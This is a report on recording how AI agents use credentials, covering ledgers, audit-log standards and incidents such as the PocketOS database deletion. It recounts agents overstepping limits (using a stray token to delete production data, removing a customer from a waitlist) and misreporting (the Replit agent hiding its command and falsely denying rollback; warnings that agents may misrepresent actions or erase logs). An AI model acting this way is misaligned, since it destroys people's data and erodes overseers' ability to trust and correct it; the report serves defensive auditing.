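# Credential ledgers, execution timelines and risk scores for AI agents

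## What agents do with credentials, and what can be recorded about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or an email service. Most tools require a credential, which is anything that proves the caller is allowed access. An organisation that gives credentials to an agent may later have to show how the agent used them, for instance after a customer complains that a private document went to a stranger.

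Three records help show what an agent does with its credentials. A credential ledger lists the credentials the agent received and records when, on what and for whom it used them each time. An execution timeline lists the agent's actions in order, with their inputs, results and any approvals. A behavioural risk score is a number or grade that estimates, from observed actions, how likely the agent's activity is to be harmful or compromised.

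### From a model's text to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how that text can trigger actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a message. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. The loop usually ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a request.

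The software around the model normally holds the credential. The model receives a description of the tool and the result of the call, but not the code that runs the tool, so a database password doesn't have to pass through the model. However, *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find a forgotten key and use it.

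Where a tool runs also determines who can record the call. If the operator's code runs the tool, that code handles every request and result and can record both. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and sometimes runs them several times before the operator receives a response. The operator must then rely on the response to know what ran.

### What a credential proves

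| Credential | What it is | What an investigator can learn from its use |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret for logging in to an account | Somebody who knew the secret logged in. A person and an agent with that person's password look the same. |
| API key | A long string that a program sends with each request to a service, and that often works until someone cancels it | Somebody who had the string made the request. |
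| Service account | An account that belongs to a program instead of a person, with its own key or password | Which account acted. If five agents share it, the account name does not separate them. |
| Short-lived token | A string that an authorization server issues for stated purposes and a short time | Which permission the caller relied on. A thief can often use the token too, until it expires. |
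| Certificate | A file that ties a name to a cryptographic key, whose secret half the caller holds and never sends | The caller held the secret half. Whose task it was working on remains open. |

API keys and many tokens are bearer credentials, so anyone who holds one can use it. NIST points out that they do not prove identity. Agents also carry them across networks and tools where they can leak. One remedy is to bind a token to a secret key that the legitimate caller keeps, so a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.

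Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. A system can identify a caller correctly and still allow the wrong actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of an ordinary permission to send email, which does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. An agent can present a valid token, pass every check and still send an email that nobody wanted sent.

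*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, treats identification, authorization, delegation and logging as separate areas of work. The standards it lists divide in much the same way. OAuth handles authorization, and delegation tokens build on OAuth and can name both an agent and the person it acts for. OpenID Connect adds user authentication, and SPIFFE gives running programs their own cryptographic identities. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type of credential is enough for an agent. For example, a certificate can identify the running program, but a separate permission has to link that program to a user and a task.

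### One email in three records

Suppose an insurance company runs an agent called claims-helper. An employee, M. Okafor, asks it to send a customer a summary of her claim. The agent reads the customer's file and sends an email. One line from each record might look like this:

| Record | Question | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Credential ledger | Which credential did the agent use, on what and for whom? | 09:14:07; token T-882; claims-helper, run 31; for M. Okafor; scope: read customer files; file 4471; allowed |
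| Execution timeline | What did the agent do, in what order and as a result of what? | 09:14:12; run 31, step 4, caused by step 3; send_email; to j.lind@example.com; attachment summary.pdf; no approval required; accepted by mail server |
| Behavioural risk score | Did the agent's behaviour look dangerous at the time? | 09:14:13; claims-helper, run 31; 72 out of 100; first email to this address, seconds after reading a customer file; alert to security team |

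The alert is a false alarm if j.lind is the customer, but if j.lind is somebody else, the company has leaked a customer's data. Both events produce the same pattern, so the score can't distinguish them. An investigator has to take the file number from the ledger and the recipient from the timeline, then look up whose address belongs to file 4471. The shared run number links the ledger lines to the timeline lines. Without it, the investigator would have to match them by time, which could fail if another run was active in the same seconds.

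Published designs for such entries contain similar fields. The minimum set in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, includes an identifier for the key, the user under whose identity the action ran, the person who approved it, the outcome and a reason code for refusals. The reason code is easy to leave out, but it is valuable because a list of successful calls omits everything the agent tried and failed to do. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, links each tool call to a session, a plan and the token that permitted it, so an investigator could find all the calls that used a certain token after the agent changed its plan.

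Surapani and colleagues propose scoring a call's risk before it runs. Deleting or sending would raise the score more than reading, and using regulated data would raise it more than using public pages. The score would also rise if untrusted text may have influenced the agent, if there are gaps in the chain of permission, or if the agent departs from its usual behaviour. The score would determine whether a permitted action needs extra approval or logging, but a low score would never override a fixed prohibition. They consider how to calibrate such a score an open question.

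This report's names for the three records are descriptive. Standards and products mostly use the terms audit log, trace and risk score, and they divide the information differently. For example, the "audit log" entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers a call from one agent to another. It includes the scopes of the caller's permission, which belong in a credential ledger, and the identifiers of the current step and the step that caused it, which belong in an execution timeline. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents, describe an OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger" that lets users check what an agent did for them. Despite its name, it is closer to what this report calls an execution timeline.

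### Where ordinary logs fall short

Logs work tolerably well for conventional business applications. An investigator can trace a changed record to a session, and the session to the person who logged in. With agents, the account often doesn't identify who acted, because organisations often let several agents share one key and people lend agents their own logins. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account leaves log entries that look exactly like the employee's own.

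Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. They consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable person behind it more dangerous than a call with no credential, because it looks legitimate. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry carries the name of a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or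 certificates.

Another difficulty is that an agent works out its own steps. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident in August 2026 in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user in Australia got around the limit on advance bookings and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. A log of bookings could show the removal, but an investigator would also need the user's request and the steps in between to learn that the assistant had come up with it alone.

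A log of an agent's actions can omit details that an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, and that the agent rewrote it and got a person's approval on the second try. Without those details, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the rules. The paper also describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. Rerunning the task is not a reliable way to recover missing details because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions on different occasions. The agencies also warn that full logs of agents are large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard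 to find.

An agent also gives its own account of events. When claims-helper reports that it has sent the summary to the customer, that report is generated text and can be wrong in the same ways as any other language model output. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid constraints or a shutdown. They advise operators to check agents' reports against system logs and to keep agents from writing to those logs. The second precaution addresses a scenario in their guidance, in which someone asks an agent to install security patches and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its broad write access allows it to.

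A better check is an independent record of the same action, written by a system the agent does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the permissions it issued, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs what it delivered. If the agent omits an email from its log or garbles the recipient, the gateway's log still shows the delivery.

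### Hashes and signatures

Records from different systems are more useful if an investigator can tell that they concern the same file and that nobody has altered the records. Two cryptographic tools help with this.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file or message. The same input always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

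A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

In Zhao's example, the mail gateway computes a hash of every attachment it delivers. If the agent's log contains the same hash, the agent logged the file that was sent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, logs a hash of every tool call's arguments instead of the arguments. An auditor who obtains the original email can check it against the hash, but cannot work out the recipient from the hash alone. The organisation also signs each entry, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one. This hash chain exposes later changes. An agent then cannot deny an action in the log, unless someone has stolen the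 signing key.

Such protection need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record of it. But a hash or signature protects only the entries that exist, so if the software never logged the email, there is nothing to verify.

### Records and responsibility

Good records alone do not make a system accountable. Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility when it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and auditing means examining that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This seems right, because assigning blame is guesswork if nobody can establish what happened.

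Even complete records do not establish who is legally responsible, so Zhao leaves that question outside what an audit of them can decide. If claims-helper did send the summary to a stranger and all three records are complete, they show that Okafor made the request, that the agent picked the wrong address and that the company required no approval for such emails. The fault could lie with Okafor, with the manager who decided against an approval step or with the agent's supplier, depending on duties that appear in none of the records.

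An approval in the log would be limited evidence of what a person intended. NIST warns that people who face a stream of requests from an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. Signing the approval proves only that someone's key approved the action, and Surapani and colleagues stress that no cryptography can prove that the person understood and intended the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks.

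## A coding agent deletes a production database

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, found a token in a file and used it to delete the company's production database. This was the live database with its customers' bookings. Nobody had given the agent the token, whereas the claims-helper agent had used one from its operator.

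The main facts come from two first-hand accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed that the agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it. The account of what the agent was doing beforehand is harder to check because it comes only from Crane's side, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that the chatbot itself supplied some of the details.

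### From a test task to a deletion

The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

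The agent needed an API token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the software. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and the instruction `volumeDelete`. Railway's API ran the instruction immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

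Deleting the volume erased production data and the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By Monday, 27 April, it had done so, and Crane announced the recovery in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's first post therefore overstated the permanent loss.

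### Four facts about one token

| Fact | For this token | Who knew it before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Crane's Railway account | Crane and Railway |
| Purpose | Adding and removing custom domains | Crane |
| Actual scope | Everything Crane's account could do, including deleting production volumes | Railway, but not Crane |
| User | The coding agent, on 24 April | Nobody, although a check could have shown that the agent was able to read the file |

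The token was dangerous because it could do more than it was meant to do. Neither account mentions a written record of its purpose. Crane knew what the token was for and Railway's system determined what it could do, so nobody could compare the two.

Crane could have looked up the token's scope in Railway's *Public API Reference*, which was online months before the incident and warned that a personal token has access to all of its owner's resources. It also described project tokens, which work in only one environment, such as staging. Crane's complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root" (has unlimited powers) is too strong. But Crane seems to be right that tokens can't be limited to particular actions. Even Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, describes no dashboard token that could change a domain but not delete a volume.

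Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the job required. Another customer, jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, had not realised that workspace tokens and account tokens were different. A reply on the forum recommended the broader account token, which solved the problem. People who learn about tokens this way will tend to end up with the most powerful kind.

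Railway could not easily tell who had used the token. Its API handled the request as it would have handled one from a deployment script, and nothing in the command that Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce identifies an agent. Railway's *Audit Logs* lists three types of actor: users, Railway's staff and Railway's automated system. A deletion with Crane's token would presumably appear as an action by Crane. Some providers record more detail. Webflow's *Workspace audit log event types*, for example, separates people from API tokens and gives the token's name if it has one. A log like that would have pointed to the domain token, but an investigator would still have needed a record from Crane's computer to connect the token's use to the agent.

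### The ledger entries that were missing

A credential ledger for PocketOS could have contained the entries below. The token's purpose, scope and final use come from the two accounts, while the identifiers, file name and past calls are invented.

| Entry | Content | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Token R-7; to J. Crane's account; purpose: custom domains; actual scope: all actions on all resources; long-lived | Before: the purpose and the scope don't match, so Crane can replace the token |
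| Location | R-7 in plain text in `old-setup.txt`; coding agent can read this file; agent's approved access: staging only | Before: Crane can delete the file or block the agent from reading it |
| Past use | R-7; 14 calls, all about domains | Before: the token has powers that nobody uses |
| Pickup | 24 April; coding agent, run 12; reads R-7; not on the agent's approved list | Seconds before: software could stop the run, but a person could hardly react in time |
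| Use | 24 April; R-7; coding agent, run 12; for J. Crane; `volumeDelete`; production volume 3d2c42fb; succeeded | After: explains the loss |

The issue entry is the most valuable and takes the least work. Whoever creates the token has to write down its purpose and copy its scope from the provider's documentation. Anyone who reads "custom domains" next to "all actions on all resources" can see that the token allows far more than its purpose requires.

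The location entry takes more work. Most inventories start from the credentials an organisation knowingly gives its agents. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, head of the identity security company Orchid, advises listing each agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its behaviour in use. Such a list for PocketOS's agent could easily have left out the domain token, because nobody had assigned it to the agent. Railway's *Authorized Apps* describes a page that shows a user every outside application with access to the account, along with its permissions and a way to revoke them. That is a good model for an inventory, but it doesn't cover a token in a text file. To find such a token, PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could open for strings that look like credentials.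 That search would still miss credentials an agent finds on the internet, as in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

Past use is only visible if the provider keeps its logs long enough. Railway keeps audit logs for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the Pro plan and 18 months on the Enterprise plan. On a 48-hour plan, the entry for a deletion on Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, the day before Crane announced the recovery.

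### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote a reply that reads like a confession. It quoted a rule against destructive commands, wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Crane confirms that the rules in the confession match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, and Railway confirms the deletion, so neither fact depends on the confession. The claim about a wrong guess matters most for judging what went wrong, because it bears on whether the agent had any indication that it was deleting live data. The confession is the only evidence for that claim in Crane's post. When Crane asked, the model probably had the rules, the command and news of the deletion in its context, and it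 could have written a convincing confession from those alone, whatever had led to the command.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations of themselves are unlikely to be real introspection. Models also tend to go along with whatever the user assumes. In an example from the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT apologises for recommending a giraffe as chief executive in an earlier conversation that never took place.

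Experiments support this. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including an earlier version of Claude Opus, an impossible task. The models had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as resetting the model's internal state but did nothing. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although they were no closer to finishing. The ratings followed the wording of the tool's description. Because they concerned the models' supposed states rather than their reasons for acting, the result applies only partly to confessions.

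Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their authors' ages, then revealed the answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had been the least accurate and most confident model when it first saw the texts. Three texts are a very small sample, but they show that a model can criticise itself fluently and still have poor judgement.

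However, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves can describe their own behaviour better than the explanations they learned from. Training may therefore eventually make confessions more useful, but an investigator would still need an independent record to check whether a particular confession was true.

An earlier deletion happened without such a check. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run software, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent did not need a stray token, because the test and live versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin's team had not realised this, so the agent had more access than they thought,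 as at PocketOS.

The Replit agent gave several accounts. According to Hackaday (2025), it first reported that the database appeared empty and that "something happened", without mentioning its own command. It later acknowledged running the command. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that rollbacks covered database changes. Hackaday nevertheless reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

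The agent's apology was partly Lemkin's doing. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had asked the agent to write a grovelling letter to Replit's support team. A letter written on request is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Would better permissions and backups have been enough?

A sceptic could reply that PocketOS didn't need a ledger, because the company left a powerful token unsecured and its host allowed instant deletion, and both problems have well-known fixes. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, is scornful of this statement because people create a token for a particular purpose. Crane's own list of demands supports the sceptic. It includes confirmation steps, narrower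 tokens, separate backups, published recovery times and limits that don't depend on the model obeying its instructions, but not better records.

Railway made the same kind of repairs. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, extends this to deletions through the API. If API deletions had been covered at the time, Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon without knowing which token the agent had used. A short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent found it.

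The sceptic is right about the lost data, but narrower permissions are a less certain remedy because someone first has to find the tokens that are too broad. Railway's *Access groups*, which explains how to limit the projects each team member can see, warns that this change does not affect what existing workspace tokens can reach and tells administrators to review those tokens too. That review needs a list of tokens, which is the first part of a ledger.

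A narrower token might not have saved PocketOS. Custom domains usually belong to the production environment, which is the one customers visit. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of every other environment, but the documentation describes nothing that would have stopped it from deleting the production volume. Preventing that would have required a limit on actions as well as environments.

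Backups can restore data that an agent has deleted, but they cannot retrieve data that it has sent to an outsider. If PocketOS's agent had used the same token to copy customer records, the company would have needed to know which records were copied, when, and where they were sent, and its backups would not have contained that information.

For a small company, delayed deletion and separate backups should still come first, because they protect data even from tokens that everyone has forgotten. A list of tokens with their purposes and actual scopes should come next. Without a log of each token use, PocketOS has little evidence of why the deletion happened besides the agent's own explanation, though a log would not have saved the database.

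## The IETF draft on agent identity: tying each credential to an agent and a person

After the deletion at PocketOS, Railway had no easy way to tell whether Jer Crane or an agent had used Crane's token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this by giving every agent its own identity and linking every permission to both the agent that uses it and the person the agent acts for. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

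The draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, is a work in progress and is not binding. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identities of running programs, has adopted it and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the draft's status page, which was last updated in September 2026. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for everything an organisation needs to issue, check and withdraw agents' permissions. The requirements described here come from version 03 of 6 July 2026, the last before the adoption.

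Kasselman and colleagues combine existing protocols, mainly SPIFFE for identity and OAuth for permissions, and define no new one. The website API Evangelist takes this as evidence that the agent identity problem is "mostly already solved". At a working group meeting in June, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards" and found it unclear how the identity and permission parts fit together. API Evangelist's view seems about right for one agent that acts for one person, but the existing standards leave more gaps once agents hand work to each other.

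### From a shared key to a grant

Suppose claims-helper and four other agents at the insurance company share one API key for reading the customer database, so the database's log doesn't show which agent made each request.

Under the draft, the company would first give each agent exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims-helper`. `insurer.example` is the trust domain, the set of systems for which one organisation issues identities, and the part after it names the agent. The identifier must stay the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. Otherwise an investigator couldn't connect log entries from March with entries from June. The identifier isn't secret, so anyone can claim to be claims-helper by typing it.

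The agent therefore needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When claims-helper starts, issuing software checks details such as which program is running and where, then issues a certificate. The certificate must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The draft doesn't specify a lifetime, but an hour would be plausible. Before the certificate expires, the agent's software requests a new one and the issuing software repeats its checks. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they are hard to replace.

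The language model must not have access to any of these credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) to make it reveal them. Sheffer had asked for this rule in a review that appears in Bu's *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (2026), a message to the working group's mailing list. Bu adds that the software holding the credentials should be able to refuse a request from the model.

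Claims-helper also needs an OAuth grant to show that it is acting for M. Okafor. It sends Okafor to the company's authorization server in a web browser. Okafor logs in there, so the agent never receives the password, then reviews and approves the permissions the agent has requested. (An approval in the agent's chat window is not a grant.) The server returns a code, which claims-helper exchanges for an access token, using its own certificate to prove which agent it is.

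| What the agent presents | What the database's log can show |
|---|---|
| Shared API key | Somebody with the key read file 4471 |
| Identifier alone | Somebody who claimed to be claims-helper read file 4471 |
| Certificate | Claims-helper read file 4471 |
| Certificate and OAuth token | Claims-helper read file 4471 for M. Okafor, with permission to read customer files until 09:20 |

If the company runs three copies of claims-helper at once, they may share an identifier, so the log still needs run numbers.

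These measures help only if the service requires them. A certificate for PocketOS's coding agent would have changed nothing, because Railway accepted Crane's token from anyone who sent it. The draft also fits some agents better than others. Sheffer points out that a company that rents an agent from a supplier may be unable to check the agent's software or issue credentials to it. According to the IETF's minutes, a participant at the working group's July meeting doubted that every agent is a "workload", the draft's term for a running program with its own identity. An agent that has only a client ID and a secret might not qualify.

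### The user and the agent in one token

Claims-helper now has a token for the customer database, but it also has to send an email. Giving the mail gateway the same token would be risky, because anyone who stole it there could use it to read customer files. The agent can instead ask the authorization server for a new token that works only at the mail gateway. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, describes this token exchange. Claims-helper sends the token it received for Okafor, along with proof of its own identity, and the server returns a token that might contain these fields:

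```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.insurer.example",
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims-helper"
  },
  "aud": "https://mail.insurer.example",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "jti": "T-883",
  "exp": 1781083200
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the user, and `act` (actor) is the agent acting for that user. The `aud` field limits the token to the mail gateway, `scope` limits it to sending mail, and `jti` is a serial number. The expiry time, given in seconds since 1970, is 09:20 UTC on 10 June 2026. The authorization server signs the whole token, so claims-helper cannot replace Okafor's name with another.

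RFC 8693 also allows a server to leave out `act`. The agent then impersonates the user, and the mail gateway's log shows only Okafor.

Now suppose claims-helper passes the email to a second agent, letter-writer, which writes and sends it. Letter-writer exchanges the token again, and the server can nest one actor inside the other:

```json
{
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/letter-writer",
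    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims-helper"
    }
  }
}
```

An investigator reads the actors from the outside in. Letter-writer is acting now, it got the task from claims-helper, and both are working for Okafor. If the chain breaks, the mail gateway loses part of this:

| What happens | What the gateway can record | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The server includes only the current agent | Letter-writer, for Okafor | Claims-helper, which chose the recipient |
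| Letter-writer uses claims-helper's token | Claims-helper, for Okafor | Letter-writer, which wrote the text |
| Letter-writer gets a token in its own name | Letter-writer | Claims-helper and Okafor |

Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that sub-agents borrow the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that agent. Another participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that works only with a secret key. The objection holds if each agent keeps its own key, but agents running inside one program that holds the key can share the credential.

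Nested actors are also weak evidence. RFC 8693 allows them, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain. Two servers can follow the standard while one keeps claims-helper in the token and the other drops it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), an earlier draft by the same group, notes that current standards treat earlier actors as "informational only". The signature on the last token proves what the last server wrote, but not that claims-helper took part. Prasad and colleagues propose several chain formats, some of them cryptographically verifiable.

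### Seven audit fields and what they leave out

Kasselman and colleagues require organisations to keep durable, tamper-evident audit logs. Each logged event must include at least the seven items below, which are filled in for the email that claims-helper sent in run 31.

| Required item | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://insurer.example/agents/claims-helper` |
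| User or system the agent acts for, if any | M. Okafor |
| Resource or tool | Mail gateway |
| Requested action and authorization decision | Send email; allowed |
| Time and an identifier that links related events | 09:14:12; run 31 |
| Security checks or risk state that influenced the decision | Certificate checks passed |
| Revocations or other remedial steps, and their cause | None |

The entry doesn't record the recipient, so it looks the same whether claims-helper sends the summary to the customer or to a stranger. What a "send email" call does depends on its arguments, so Surapani and colleagues list them as a separate part of every tool call, next to the operation and its target. On 1 September 2026, a thread began on the working group's mailing list about a related problem, how to bind permissions to specific tool-call arguments (IETF, 2026).

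In the draft's defence, the list is only a minimum. The draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a task's complete chain of actions, which would be hard without a record of the arguments. A log of every recipient is also sensitive in itself. Still, many developers will implement only the minimum.

Storing a hash of the recipient's address would be a compromise, but anyone with a list of customers' addresses could hash each one and look for a match. To prevent that, the company would have to mix a secret key into the hash, so that only an auditor with the key could make the comparison.

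The list also omits the token. If Okafor has approved two grants for claims-helper, the seven items don't show which one permitted the email. Elsewhere in the draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log an identifier or hash of each token. A credential ledger needs that identifier or hash as an eighth item.

### Signed requests and changing permissions

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a way to cover a request's arguments. Before a request goes out, the software that decides whether to allow it creates a signed record called a Permit. The Permit contains the decision and a hash of the request's body, which for an email would normally include the recipient. A second record, the Closure Record, contains a hash of the request that the software actually sent. If someone changes the recipient after the policy check,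 the two hashes differ.

Matching hashes prove only that the company sent what it had approved. If the policy check approves an email to a stranger, the Permit will still be valid. The hash also leaves out the request's web address and headers, so it would miss a recipient that appears there. Munoz suggests an additional signature to cover them, but the reference implementation doesn't create one.

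That implementation comes from Keel API, the company where Munoz works. Munoz acknowledges that it doesn't fill in the user an agent acts for, record a fingerprint of the credential or compute a risk score. For now, its records protect the email's recipient but omit Okafor. Usefully, it takes the agent's identity from the credential and overrides any other name the caller gives.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address a different problem, which is that an agent's permissions can change while it works. A user may approve an extra step, an agent may pass on part of its authority, or a token may expire. Their draft, like Munoz's, is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted. It describes four kinds of record:

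- Interaction records contain prompts, answers and approvals.
- Action records describe calls to tools and services.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, with what limits.
- Authorization transition records contain the permissions before and after a change, its cause and who made it.

In one of their examples, a user's approval changes an agent's permissions from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. An auditor who puts all such changes in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. Kasselman and colleagues' seven items would help less here, because they include revocations but not a permission's scope or an approval that widens it.

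The example records in the draft share a trace identifier, as if they came from one task. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user approves write access to the calendar, which the agent could previously only read. If the records did come from one task, the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had permission, and it passed on an email permission that it doesn't appear to have had. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the examples illustrative and probably wrote them separately, so these mismatches don't indicate a flaw in the design. But an auditor of a real agent should look for both kinds.

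Another discrepancy is that the example token's `sub` field holds the agent, whereas Kasselman and colleagues use that field for the user. A blog post, *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, warns that both uses occur in practice and that two systems can follow the standards and still differ on who is acting for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format across several types of token. Until the services adopt a common format, anyone merging their logs into a ledger has to check what each service puts in `sub`.

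Kühlewind and Birkholz also want each participant to keep its own records. Their example is a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Records from all three agents would show where the request changed, and so whom to ask for a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to be independent of the agent, and concede that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

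### A credential ledger for one task

Later the same morning, Okafor asks claims-helper to deal with claim 4502, and the agent starts run 32. The ledger below combines entries from the authorization server and the company's services, and claims-helper can't write to any of their logs. Every row would also contain the agent's identifier, Okafor's name and the run number. To keep the example short, one token works at all the services.

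| Row | Time | Event | Token or grant | Details | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Issue | T-890, under grant G-12 | Scopes: read files, change claims, send email; expires 10:15:00 | Authorization server |
| 2 | 10:03:20 | Use | T-890 | Read file 4502; allowed | Customer database |
| 3 | 10:06:41 | Refusal | T-890 | Pay claim 4502; token has no payment scope | Payment service |
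| 4 | 10:14:30 | Renewal | T-891, under grant G-12 | Same scopes; replaces T-890; expires 10:29:30 | Authorization server |
| 5 | 10:20:00 | Revocation | G-12 and all its tokens | By security team, because of row 3 | Authorization server |
| 6 | 10:21:12 | Use | T-891 | Send email; keyed hash of recipient; allowed | Mail gateway |

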